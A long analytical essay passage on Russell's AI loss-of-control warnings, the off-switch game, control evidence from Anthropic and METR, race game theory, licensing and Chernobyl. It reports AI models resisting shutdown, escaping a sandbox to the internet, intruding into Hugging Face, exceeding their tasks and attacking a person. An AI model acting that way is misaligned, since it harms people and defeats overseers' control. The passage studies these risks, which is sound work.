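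Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept this and think that ignoring the human is sometimes right. A self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the toddler an off switch. They also model people who mostly make mistakes when little is at stake, and a robot that is unsure enough will still defer to them. However, a machine far more capable than any human might reasonably treat every adult like that toddler.

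The same arithmetic causes a problem over time, because a robot that learns from watching people becomes more certain of what they want and so has less reason to wait. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that even a robot that understands human wishes perfectly could choose something disastrous if it lacks some fact about the world that the human knows. This is a good reason to keep the off switch, despite the argument that such a robot no longer needs one, but it is a weaker reason if the robot also knows more about the world than people do. They also acknowledge that a robot with other ways of learning what people want might disable the switch first, find out, and then decide.

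The objection that seems hardest to answer is that the robot's starting beliefs, which statisticians call its prior, may be wrong. The robot uses these beliefs to calculate the value of waiting. If its prior rules out the possibility that an action is harmful, it will calculate no benefit from waiting, however harmful the action really is. Designers could make the robot less sure of itself, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that too much uncertainty makes it less useful, and that the loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes the same need for a fine balance. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that, when humans are not fully rational, a robot will leave its switch alone only if it is uncertain. But its worked example assumes that the human and the robot both know the prior,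 which the paper itself describes as unlikely in practice.

The robot in the game aims at the human's good because its designers gave it that goal. But companies make today's leading systems by training them on human writing and then rewarding them for completing tasks, and it isn't clear how to give such a system the right goal and the right doubts about that goal.

In November 2026 Russell suggested a different reason why AI might resist people. He told a conference in New Delhi that AI was acquiring a survival instinct from the humans it learns from, according to Hindustan Times' *AI that learns from humans is picking up our survival instinct* (2026). This would give it a reason to act pre-emptively against people if it faced a general threat. The idea fits the "retaliatory warning" he had described to Whitworth a year earlier, but differs from the coffee argument, which doesn't assume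 any such instinct. Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of the field, still relies on something closer to the coffee argument. *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (Ma, 2026) reports his view that a system could develop harmful subgoals while pursuing whatever goal people had given it.

Both could be true of the same system, but they call for different remedies. Uncertainty about what people want removes the robot's calculated reason to protect itself, though it would not obviously remove a habit copied from human writing.

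### Where control stood in late 2026

Some of the best outside evidence comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. In its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, Anthropic rated the risk from misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its makers did not intend, as "low". The company had rated it "very low" in its previous report, as the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) noted. Anthropic argued that its models were unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and that its safeguards would probably limit any catastrophic harm from the misalignment it already knew about. But it admitted that those capabilities might be stronger than it believed, and that models might notice they are being tested more often than it believed.

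*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was a fairly light outside check, done for METR in October. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they relied entirely on the company's own account of its models. They also had less access than the company has since described for independent evaluators. Anthropic had the right to veto the review but removed nothing, and METR says none of its conclusions changed.

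In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) examined the danger from AI that speeds up AI research. It agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Anthropic gave METR a large amount of other non-public data for this review, so its conclusions are better supported.

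That verdict applies only to the models of July, and Anthropic warns in its report that relevant abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models get bigger. Russell is concerned that such growth leads to a "loss-of-control transition", which he defines, in the podcast that Gardels quotes, as the point at which an AI system is capable enough to achieve its objectives whether or not they match what people want. Gardels's headline says that AI has entered this transition, but Russell seems to place it in the future, since he goes on to talk about what comes "before that loss-of-control transition happens".

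Russell thinks we may already have passed an earlier and less visible point, when the time left before loss of control becomes shorter than the time needed to solve the control problem. Most of the people he talks to believe we have. This is a judgment, since nobody can measure either length of time. Slower development could in principle reverse the change by leaving more time for research. Russell adds that people in the companies tell him they are "not really even working on" the control problem. That can't be literally true of Anthropic, whose report describes its monitoring and alignment tests at length, though it may well be a fair complaint about priorities.

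METR's November review fits this account better than it fits Russell's claim in Delhi that loss of control was already happening. His February examples did not support that claim. Later events, including an OpenAI model's intrusion into the AI platform Hugging Face, were better examples. By late November, Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* (2026) judged that his warning about agents seemed true.

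### The view that the problem is overstated

Cashmore (2026), in *AI Can Destroy Humanity. But Why Would It?*, argues that people imagine AI rising against them because they attribute to it human emotions and drives that machines don't have. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) likewise says that stories about AI's will to survive reveal more about people than about language models. This tendency explains much of the excitement over Moltbook, and it is fair to criticize Russell for it when he describes the Matplotlib attack as "revenge". But this criticism doesn't answer the coffee argument, which requires only that a machine have a goal and be able to see that a shutdown would get in the way.

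A sceptic could reply that current systems do not pursue a single goal as relentlessly as the coffee robot. MJ Rathbun, for example, apologised when people criticised it. This is a real difficulty in applying the 2016 model to chatbots and agents. But if today's systems are too unlike the robot in the game to pose the same danger, Russell's remedy may not work on them either.

Others would treat AI agents like any other unreliable software. Engineers can limit what an agent has access to, require a person to approve important actions, and record everything it does. Zahra Timsah, who runs an AI governance company, told Huamani that agents are bound to misbehave when nobody has properly defined their scope. The attack on Shambaugh would probably not have appeared if the agent had needed its owner's approval to publish. In a British government test, a model went beyond its task in nine of 43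 runs and affected real people and organisations. The testers had deliberately left internet access on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) says this is no longer their standard practice.

Fixes like these work as long as the failures are small enough to learn from and the system can't get around the fixes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues doubted that this would last and suggested that an advanced AI might be no easier to switch off than AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's champion Go program, is to beat at Go. In its own risk report, Anthropic considers the hardest case, in which a model is thoroughly misaligned and nobody has noticed. The company thinks this very unlikely, but in that case it rates catastrophic harm as only "somewhat likely to be mitigated".

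In *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, Franzen (2026) is more concerned about people who use AI to oppress, hurt and kill other people. This is compatible with much of what Russell says, since one of his examples of a Chernobyl-scale disaster is a pandemic that somebody engineers with AI. Someone who thinks the control problem is overstated can therefore still expect such a disaster, but has less reason to accept the company head's view that it would be the best case.

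## Why company heads say they cannot stop, and the limits Russell wants governments to set

The company head in Russell's story looked to governments because he did not believe companies could stop on their own. Russell gave the usual reason in an AFP interview that Courthouse News printed. He said each of the main company heads "wants to disarm" but cannot do so "unilaterally" because investors would fire anyone who tried. Russell could be right about what the heads want and wrong about what investors would do, or the reverse.

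### Two kinds of race

Game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, has two simple models of a race like this. In both, two companies each decide whether to stop or continue without knowing what the other will do. The numbers below rank the outcomes from 4 (best) to 1 (worst), with company A's ranking first in each pair.

| What the companies do | Prisoner's dilemma | Assurance game |
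|---|---|---|
| Both stop | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |
| A continues, B stops | 4, 1 | 3, 1 |
| A stops, B continues | 1, 4 | 1, 3 |
| Both continue | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |

The games differ only in whether a company would rather win alone or stop together. In the prisoner's dilemma it would rather win alone. A gets 4 by continuing and 3 by stopping if B stops, and 2 by continuing and 1 by stopping if B continues, so A does better by continuing in either case. B reasons the same way, so both continue and get 2, although both would have preferred the 3 they would get if both stopped. In the assurance game A does best by matching B. If B stops, A gets 4 by stopping and 3 by continuing, so A would stop if it were sure that B would too.

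If the payoffs are amounts and not just rankings, A should stop when it thinks B is more than 50 per cent likely to stop. If stopping alone would ruin the company, and is worth −5 instead of 1, A needs to be more than 87.5 per cent sure. Extra rivals make it harder to be sure that everyone will stop. If there are four, each 90 per cent likely to stop independently of the others, the chance that all four stop is about 66 per cent. Companies that all want to stop could therefore keep racing for years.

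Russell's words fit the assurance game better than the prisoner's dilemma. A company head who wants to disarm, but not alone, seems to be saying that he would stop if the others did. This isn't conclusive, because players in a prisoner's dilemma also prefer a joint stop to a joint race, and any of them could truthfully say that he can't stop unilaterally. The difference would appear only once his rivals had stopped, when he would either stop too or keep going and have the market to himself.

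The remedy depends on which game the companies are in. In an assurance game, they mainly need reliable information about one another, so inspectors and a shared date for stopping might be enough. In a prisoner's dilemma, this information doesn't help, because a company that knows its rival has stopped still gains by continuing. Somebody has to penalize companies that continue. With the numbers above, any penalty worth more than 1 would make stopping the better choice. Governments have the power to impose fines, but companies cannot fine each other.

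Which game the heads are in also depends on how dangerous they think AI is. Suppose winning alone is worth 4, or −20 if the AI causes a catastrophe. If the chance of catastrophe is above about 4 per cent, winning alone is worth less on average than the 3 a company gets from a joint stop. A head who believes the risk is 25 per cent should therefore prefer the joint stop. A rival who thinks the danger is imaginary would still prefer to win, and he could spoil the agreement for everyone else.

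### What the heads said in 2026

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which says that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a slowdown, because the world currently has no way to slow the leading companies together. They did not ask for an immediate slowdown.

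Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, went further in September, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that companies must improve their models more slowly. He thought a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from their failures, but he now believed that an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the danger. He worried that AI was speeding up its own development, and that within six to twelve months a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. That much damage is near the bottom of the range of costs Russell gave for a Chernobyl-scale disaster.

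Amodei divided his plan by who would have to act. Anthropic would immediately give outside evaluators the kind of access its own employees have, to check whether it kept its promises. Limiting the pace of progress would require an agreement among companies in democratic countries, with government support, and a worldwide slowdown would require an agreement with authoritarian states as well. Companies in an assurance game need such evaluators to verify each other's behaviour. But Amodei also wanted governments to force his rivals to admit them, which suggests he didn't expect reassurance alone to work.

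Other company heads replied within days. Sam Altman said OpenAI would match the promise on evaluators (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*). He also told his staff that the company might slow its most advanced work and would seek to coordinate with other companies (Free Press Journal, *Sam Altman Tells OpenAI Staff Company May Slow Cutting-Edge AI Development*). Elon Musk, the founder of xAI, posted "Dario is right" and repeated his view that AGI is a greater danger than nuclear weapons (Gibson, 2026, *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*).

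Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the direction was correct but the details needed work (Hindustan Times, *After Musk and Altman, Google DeepMind founder backs Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, 2026). *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) describes his own proposal, made in July, for an American-led standards body that would vet frontier models before release and slow the whole industry if necessary. He modelled it on FINRA, the private body that polices American stockbrokers.

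His co-founder Shane Legg thought Amodei's proposal worth considering, according to the Chinese news site Ifeng's *DeepMind联合创始人警告* (2026). Ifeng also reported on an article by two DeepMind researchers, Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan, who feared that competition would weaken companies' incentive to build models whose reasoning people can read. They thought regulation could help. Dragan is one of Russell's co-authors on the off-switch paper.

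Mark Zuckerberg of Meta disagreed. According to Avi Blizovsky's report for an Israeli science site, *האם צריך להאט את מרוץ הבינה המלאכותית?* (2026), he said any company can slow down when it needs to, without waiting for an industry agreement. If he is right, the heads who say they can't act alone are making excuses, but his point applies best to a fault in one company's own model, which that company can fix while the others carry on. The danger Amodei described comes from the pace of the whole industry, and one company's delay does little to reduce it if rivals take the lead.

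Amodei and Altman both returned to the subject at the end of November. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, said Anthropic would wait 14 days before using any new advanced model to help build its successors and had postponed the main training of its next model from November to January. Altman called for limits on how intelligent AI can become relative to people. According to Landymore's *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (2026), he said OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than surrender control of the future to it, and he thought every leading company should make the same commitment.

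### Slowing down is not disarming

None of these heads offered to stop, even on the condition that everyone else did too. According to NDTV, Russell named Amodei in Delhi as the one head who had said in public "I wish I could stop". (He then said he had heard similar things privately from "the other CEOs", one of whom made the Chernobyl remark, so that unnamed CEO is presumably not Amodei.) But Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". Only "infeasible" matches Russell's account. One of Amodei's reasons, that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI before democracies do, depends on the race. His other reasons, that AI will bring great benefits and that he thinks people can build it safely, would still apply if every rival stopped.

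Altman's position is similar. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, he and the company's president, Greg Brockman, wrote that it was "imperative to continue building smarter AI" and that competition helps prevent a concentration of power. Russell may still be right about what these men tell him in private, but their public statements fit the payoff table better if "stop" is changed to "slow down".

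Anthropic's waiting period gives a rough idea of how much a company will slow down alone. Amodei proposed that the law should require all companies to wait 60 to 90 days. His own company will wait 14, though he said it might increase this. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimated the effects using a model built by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. If Anthropic kept to 14 days throughout, this would delay AI that fully automates AI research by about two weeks. A 60-to-90-day rule would delay it by about two months. Putting off the training run would delay dangerous abilities by only two or three days, although Lifland thought the model somewhat underestimated this. These are median results from very uncertain forecasts.

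Häggström (2026) was scathing in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. After the September essay, he had compared Amodei to someone driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who offers to slow to 50. He now thought 85 was more accurate. Lifland was kinder and saw some value in practising the technique. A small voluntary delay can also reassure rivals, because a company that gives something up now is more believable than one that promises to stop later. But a 14-day delay is too small a sacrifice for rivals to learn much from it.

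US antitrust law is an obstacle even for company heads who would slow down further together, because it restricts agreements between competitors, and a pact to develop products more slowly looks much like a cartel. According to Constantin, Amodei wants the American government to grant a waiver. In *Coordinated pausing*, Alaga and Schuett describe what companies might then agree to. Each would test its models for dangerous abilities, pause the relevant work if a model failed, and tell the others, who would pause similar work until adequate safeguards were in place. This would suit an assurance game well, but in a prisoner's dilemma a company would be tempted to choose easier tests or keep quiet about a failure.

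### Whether investors would fire them

No leading company has stopped, so nobody has tested Russell's claim about investors directly. Smaller delays give some evidence against it. Gibson reported that OpenAI delayed the launch of its Astra model in September to strengthen safeguards. OpenAI also paused training that month after a model escaped from its sandbox, the closed environment it was supposed to run in, and reached the internet. Altman kept his job. Anthropic's shares rose about 8 per cent to $98.85 on the morning it announced its delays, according to The Straits Times. They had fallen below their $83 offer price the week before.

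One morning's trading is weak evidence, because the share was volatile and had been on the market for less than a month. Investors may have been reacting to other news, or may have liked a short delay that made an expensive accident less likely. They would probably feel differently about a company that gave up its next model altogether. Reuters presented the choice of 14 days instead of 60 to 90 as a sign of investor pressure on AI companies.

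Russell's claim also fits some company heads better than others. Zuckerberg controls most of the votes at Meta, so outside investors can't remove him, and Hassabis answers to Google's parent company, Alphabet. Altman is more exposed to pressure from investors. When OpenAI's board dismissed him in November 2023, it complained about his candour, not about the speed of development. Microsoft, OpenAI's biggest investor, offered him a job, and he was back in charge of OpenAI within days. This suggests that investors have a large say in who runs such a company.

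Investors can also put a company in a prisoner's dilemma, even if its head sincerely prefers a joint slowdown. This happens if shareholders would prefer to have the market to themselves and would replace him for slowing down even after his rivals had done so. In that case Russell is right that only a law would help, though "wants to disarm" would describe only the companies' heads.

### Whether the warnings serve the companies

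Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, noted that talk of extinction had returned to the news just as AI companies were about to sell shares to the public and their products were taking off. Saying that a product might end the world makes it sound very powerful. A coordinated slowdown could also help the leading companies financially by letting them spend less on outpacing each other. Amodei said such a slowdown would not require them to sacrifice "commercial advantage". According to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for 'Pacing' AI Development* (2026), Altman thought the shift towards safety would be worth its cost because it would maintain confidence in American companies.

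Some of the warnings are hard to explain this way. The September debate began when a researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned from Anthropic and accused both it and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. Franzen reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, then put the chance of AI causing human extinction within the next decade at more than 10 per cent. That estimate is unlikely to reassure prospective investors. Amodei also wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness even if they obey every new AI law, and he wants American states to be free to pass stricter rules than the federal government's. A company that wanted regulation to shield it would ask for the opposite. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes and endorses both positions in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

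A sincere company head and a cynical one could both ask for shared limits, so their motives may matter less than they seem to. It is more useful to look at whether a company accepts limits that hurt its business. Amodei says Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for safety. Mowshowitz thinks it sometimes does the right thing when that hurts its business and sometimes doesn't. That seems fair, since the company took 14 days and recommended at least 60.

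### An acceptable level for each kind of harm

Russell told NDTV that governments should look at the risks and "set acceptable levels of risk for each type of consequence". A regulator would set a maximum probability for each harm, and a developer that could not show it stayed below that maximum would not be allowed to go ahead, whatever its head's motives. The regulator might tolerate a fairly high chance that a chatbot gives somebody bad tax advice, a much lower chance that it helps to black out a city, and an almost negligible chance that it causes human extinction.

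That makes it a form of licensing, in which nobody may build or release a system until an authority has approved its safety. Russell argued for licensing again in a June 2026 Guardian article, according to AInauten's machine-written summary, *Will it take a 'Chernobyl-scale disaster' for us to regulate AI?* The title is Russell's and rephrases the company head's belief as a question.

Russell gave no figures in NDTV's report, but he has given some elsewhere. He gave Whitworth a meltdown limit of one in ten million per year, though another report of his argument gives it as one in a million. For human extinction, he suggests a limit between one in 100 million and one in a billion per year. Extinction would be far more than a hundred times worse than a meltdown, so these limits are not especially strict by comparison. With eight billion people alive, a yearly extinction risk of one in 100 million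 means 80 expected deaths a year, not counting the people who would never be born.

### Is AI really a million times too dangerous?

Russell says that AI is between 100,000 and a million times more dangerous than it should be. This means a yearly extinction risk of 0.1 to 1 per cent if the limit is one in 100 million per year, or 0.01 to 0.1 per cent if the limit is one in a billion.

Amodei's 25 per cent estimate can't be compared directly with these figures because it is a total risk with no stated period. Dividing it by one in 100 million gives 25 million, but this compares a risk over many years with a limit for one year. If a total risk P is spread evenly over n years, the risk in each year is 1 − (1 − P)^(1/n).

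| Total risk | Spread over | Risk per year | Times the limit of one in 100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% (Amodei) | 10 years | 2.8% | 2.8 million |
| 25% (Amodei) | 25 years | 1.1% | 1.1 million |
| 25% (Amodei) | 100 years | 0.29% | 290,000 |
| 10% (Hubinger) | 10 years | 1.0% | 1.0 million |

Hubinger's estimate is the most useful one here because it covers a stated period. He said "greater than" 10 per cent, so the last row is a minimum, and it falls almost exactly at the top of Russell's range. Russell's multiple is therefore consistent with what people inside the industry say, but it is too low for shorter periods.

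Hubinger's estimate, however, is for extinction, while Amodei's is for catastrophic harm, which could fall well short of that. If only a tenth of Amodei's 25 per cent were extinction, the risk over 25 years would be about 100,000 times the limit, at the bottom of Russell's range. Pascal's Chatbot Q&As, a machine-written summary of one of Russell's talks, reports him as saying that Altman, Amodei and Musk put the risk of extinction at 10 to 30 per cent. But the summary also wrongly includes Musk among the signatories of a 2023 statement on extinction, so it is not a reliable source for the numbers.

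Spreading the risk evenly across the years is also an assumption. If the danger is concentrated in the few years when AI first overtakes people, the risk in those years is much higher than the average. Amodei rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster, because he thinks the risk depends on how carefully companies work. This is a good objection to treating the 25 per cent figure as fixed, but a company that wants a licence would still have to show how far its care has reduced the risk.

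Russell's claim that the risk is too high does not depend much on the industry's numbers. A limit of one in 100 million per year allows a total risk of about one in four million over 25 years. Even the 0.0001 per cent that Balaraman Ravindran dismissed is one in a million, which would be about four times too high as a total for that period. Almost anyone who takes the danger seriously will therefore conclude that AI exceeds Russell's limit, although they may disagree greatly about how far.

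### The case for and against licensing

A limit this strict is hard to enforce because nobody can observe such small risks. If a system has run for n years without a failure, statisticians can be 95 per cent confident only that the yearly risk is below about 3/n. Showing a risk below one in 100 million this way would take some 300 million years. Nuclear engineers have a smaller version of this problem, since the world's power reactors have run for only about 20,000 reactor-years. They instead calculate the chance of a meltdown from the failure rates of pumps, valves and other parts. Nobody understands the inside of a large AI model well enough to calculate its risk in this way.

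Benthall makes the more basic complaint that people who warn of extinction rarely say what the hazard is. He divides risk into a hazard, the things exposed to it and their vulnerability, and he finds "AI" too vague to count as a hazard. Russell's rule partly addresses this, because a regulator can't set a level for each kind of harm without first defining the harms. Extinction is easy enough to define, but it is much harder to list the ways AI might cause it.

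Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, argues that there is currently no way, even in theory, to make a convincing case that a model capable of great harm is safe. He criticises a scheme close to Russell's, in which a company must persuade outside auditors that its model won't cause harm or escape control. Without an agreed standard, he expects the auditors to rely on judgement and commercial pressure to push them towards approval, so that companies would continue much as before but with official approval. He also worries that a rule about releasing models comes too late, since thieves could steal a dangerous model, or the method for making it, before anyone applied to release it.

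Russell would presumably answer that the problem of proof supports his case. If a company cannot show that a reactor is safe, the authority refuses permission to build it, and the company has to improve the design. On this view, the lack of a method of proof is a reason to withhold licences until somebody finds one. The logic is sound, but it depends on a regulator willing to refuse some of the world's richest companies for years. Westover's main objection is that no such regulator will exist.

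He prefers rules that don't require anyone to estimate a probability. Companies might have to wait six months before using a new model for AI research, or limit the computing power they use for such research to a tenth of its level at the end of 2026. An inspector can check a date or a computing budget much more easily than a one-in-100-million risk. But limits like these only delay the problem, and governments would still need a safety standard to decide when to lift them. Westover accepts this and wants researchers to develop a science of risk assessment in the meantime.

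The two approaches can also work together. Lifland, whose group published Westover's article, agrees that decisions to block a model would be contested judgements. He still wants governments to have that power, because the alternative is to trust companies to weigh the public's risks against their own profits. Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, treats the ability to measure risk and the ability to hold back development as separate requirements for safety. Licensing needs both, but at present governments could acquire the ability to hold back development much sooner.

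Small companies complain instead that licensing would favour large ones, which can afford the lawyers and the tests. Amodei replies, according to Lawfare, that rules should lower the hurdles for young companies that are not working at the frontier. That would protect most start-ups, since few could afford to train a frontier model anyway, but one trying to catch up with the leaders would face the full cost of a licence just as it became a serious competitor. A body like the one Hassabis proposed might add to the problem if the leading companies had a large say in running it, as brokers do at FINRA. Still, it may be worth accepting fewer makers of a product that might cause a catastrophe.

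Foreign rivals are the hardest problem, because a licence binds only the companies that a government can reach. American licensing could end the race between Anthropic and OpenAI but not the one between the United States and China, where countries face the same incentives as the companies. Amodei argues, as Mowshowitz summarises it, that America has enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to hold China back, such as tighter controls on chips. Westover estimates the lead at several months but thinks it is larger in practice, since much Chinese progress follows American work.

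A lead of several months would be long enough for a 90-day wait, but not for the many years that Lifland thinks are necessary to make the risk very small. He therefore wants the United States to pause as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate. This treats the race between countries as an assurance game. If it turned out to be a prisoner's dilemma, with China determined to race whatever happened, he would have the United States resume, as slowly as it could without losing.

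The Toda Peace Institute's *the limits of a coalition of democracies* argues that agreement among friendly countries is not enough for risks as large as those Amodei describes. It calls for the United Nations to begin work on verification before the next big leap in AI, drawing on the experience of arms control, and for an international body that could restrict the most dangerous systems. Distrustful rivals have accepted inspections before, but checking that a data centre is not training a forbidden model would be much harder than counting missiles. A country that doubts the inspections has the same reason to continue developing AI as a company that doubts its competitors.

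## What Chernobyl changed, and when disasters lead to regulation

The company head in Russell's story assumed that a disaster like Chernobyl would lead governments to regulate. Chernobyl is an awkward example, because governments already licensed nuclear reactors in 1986 and only tightened the rules after the accident. Disasters have led to new kinds of regulation in other fields, most clearly in medicine, and some of those disasters killed far fewer people than Chernobyl did.

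### The accident and its toll

The plant's Unit 4 reactor exploded at 1:23 a.m. on 26 April 1986, during a safety test. The operators wanted to know whether a turbine still spinning after a power cut could drive the cooling pumps until the diesel generators started. They had let the reactor's power fall too low, and to raise it they pulled out nearly all the control rods, which absorb neutrons and slow the reaction. In this Soviet design, the RBMK, the reaction sped up when cooling water turned to steam. The rods also had graphite sections at their lower ends, so when the operators pressed the emergency shutdown button, the descending rods briefly sped up the reaction at the bottom of the core. The power surged and destroyed the reactor.

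In *Chernobyl Accident 1986*, the World Nuclear Association, which represents the nuclear industry, attributes the accident to a flawed reactor design and poorly trained staff, and estimates that at least 5 per cent of the core escaped. The Soviet government told local people nothing for 36 hours, according to *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power*, a preliminary economics study by Makarin, Qian and Wang (2024). It admitted the accident on 28 April, after monitors in Sweden had detected the fallout.

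Two workers died that night, and 28 more people died of radiation sickness within weeks. Gale, a doctor who treated the victims in Moscow, counts 32 early deaths in the review *Chernobyl at 40 years* (2026). By mid-2005, experts had directly attributed fewer than 50 deaths to the radiation.

Estimates of the final toll vary much more. WHO's *Chernobyl* (2005), which summarises the work of more than 100 scientists for eight United Nations bodies and three governments, projected up to 4,000 deaths among the 600,000 most exposed people. About 150,000 of those people would die of cancer anyway, so 4,000 more would raise the number by less than 3 per cent, too little to detect reliably. *The Chernobyl Accident 20 Years On* (Baverstock and Williams, 2006) derived a total of about 60,000 fatal cancers from an earlier United Nations estimate of the radiation dose. It also cited a newer estimate of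 16,000 (range 7,000 to 38,000), which assumed less than half that dose.

The totals differ mainly because of whom they count. Most projections add up everyone's doses and multiply the sum by a fixed risk, commonly about 5 per cent per sievert (the unit of radiation dose). This method predicts 500 deaths if a million people each receive 10 thousandths of a sievert, and the same number if ten million each receive one thousandth, which is less than most people get from natural sources in a year. Including hundreds of millions of lightly exposed Europeans therefore adds thousands of deaths, as long as even the smallest dose carries some risk. Radiation authorities assume this when they set safety limits. But the main evidence for it comes from survivors of the atomic bombs in Japan, and *Comparing dose response of cancer incidence in Sweden* describes results at low doses that are statistically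 significant in some analyses and not in others.

Baverstock and Williams thought the official message was too reassuring in 2006. Hiroshima gave a good reason to wait, because doctors had found increases only in leukaemia and thyroid cancer after twenty years, and the rise in other cancers became clear later. Another twenty years on, Gale finds about 7,000 extra thyroid cancers among people exposed as children, with fewer than ten deaths, but no convincing increase in any other cancer. He says a small increase could still be there, and calls the projections "fundamentally unverifiable". Nobody will ever be able to count the deaths, but the number is probably in the thousands and could be in the tens of thousands.

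Other harms are easier to measure. The Soviet authorities moved 116,000 people almost at once and about 350,000 in all. WHO says the later moves did little to reduce exposure, and it called the effect on mental health the accident's largest public health problem. Makarin and colleagues put the cost of the emergency response and clean-up at $68 billion in 2019 prices. Belarus was still spending 22 per cent of its national budget on the consequences in 1991. The Nation's *30 Years After the Chernobyl Meltdown* puts the total economic damage at hundreds of billions of dollars. The spending has not ended, because a drone tore a hole in the shelter over the ruined reactor in February 2025. Ukrainian officials say the drone was Russian, as Arhirova (2026) reported for the Associated Press.

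### How large a "Chernobyl-scale" disaster would be

The phrase could mean several very different things, depending on which of these numbers the speaker has in mind.

| Measure | Chernobyl | Russell's AI scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths within months | About 30 | Not given separately |
| Deaths in total | Up to 4,000 (WHO); 16,000 to 60,000 (Baverstock and Williams) | Thousands to millions |
| People moved | About 350,000 | Not given |
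| Cost | $68 billion for clean-up; perhaps hundreds of billions in all | Several hundred billion to trillions of dollars |

Chernobyl's early death toll was slightly lower than that of the Hindenburg fire, which killed 36 people. The bottom of Russell's range is close to WHO's projection for Chernobyl. A million deaths would be 250 times that projection and about 17 times the highest estimate in the table, so most of his range is well above the estimated death tolls for Chernobyl.

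The four scenarios he sketched for Whitworth also differ in how closely they resemble Chernobyl. The financial crash and the breakdown of communications are closest, because most of the damage would be economic and most of the deaths would be indirect and hard to count. A war or civil conflict would kill people more visibly, but historians might argue for decades over how far AI had caused it. The "small engineered pandemic" is the least like Chernobyl, because its victims would die within months, each with a diagnosis, and there could be a million of them even in a pandemic considered small.

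Chernobyl frightened people for reasons besides the number of deaths. Nobody outside the plant could see or smell the radiation, it crossed borders, and parents in countries far from Ukraine wondered whether milk was safe. The disaster also had an obvious cause. An AI disaster could kill many more people and still have less political effect if people couldn't agree that AI was to blame.

### Treaties and repairs after 1986

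The quickest result was an agreement to share information. On 26 September 1986, five months after the explosion, members of the IAEA, the international nuclear agency, adopted two conventions. One obliges a country to warn others promptly of an accident that could send radiation across its borders, and it came into force the next month. The other sets out how countries can request and provide help in a radiation emergency. The IAEA had already published voluntary guidelines on both subjects in 1984 and 1985, so negotiators had a starting point. The conventions also placed little burden on governments, since neither requires them to build safer reactors.

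Engineers made the RBMK safer by changing the control rods and the fuel, requiring operators to keep more rods in the core, and cutting the time for an emergency shutdown from 18 seconds to 12. They also added a much faster shutdown system. The slow shutdown was mainly a Soviet problem, although GZERO Media (2026) says countries everywhere installed faster shutdown systems. The other three reactors at Chernobyl went back into service, and the last ran until December 2000.

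In May 1989 the world's nuclear operators founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators, whose members inspect one another's plants and share reports of faults. The association keeps inspection results confidential, which helps make the inspections frank but also makes it hard for the public to judge how well they work.

A treaty on the safety of the reactors themselves took much longer. Countries adopted the Convention on Nuclear Safety in June 1994, and it came into force in October 1996, more than ten years after the accident. It requires each country to have a licensing system and a regulator separate from the bodies that promote nuclear power, but it sets only general principles and leaves detailed standards to each country. Every three years, countries report on their own performance and question each other about it. A country that does badly faces embarrassment but no penalty.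 A country that can't make an old reactor safe should close it "as soon as practically possible", but may consider its energy needs and the economic cost when choosing the date. After the 2011 accident at Fukushima in Japan, Switzerland proposed an amendment with firmer rules on reactor design. The parties adopted a non-binding declaration instead in 2015.

These treaties are worth having, but they do far less than the company head wanted from governments. National regulators still hold the power to refuse a reactor permission to operate, and most nuclear countries had given them that power long before Chernobyl. The United States has required licences for civilian reactors since 1954. Britain set up its system in 1959, two years after a fire at its Windscale reactor.

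The Soviet Union set up a nuclear safety regulator too, in 1983, but it was too weak to stand up to the ministries that built and ran the reactors. Tests that year at Ignalina, a new RBMK plant in Lithuania, showed that descending control rods could briefly strengthen the reaction. The designers informed other plants but did not fix the rods. A formal licensing system therefore did not protect against a known fault. An incident at Leningrad in 1975 had already exposed some of the same weaknesses.

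### Reform without deaths at Three Mile Island

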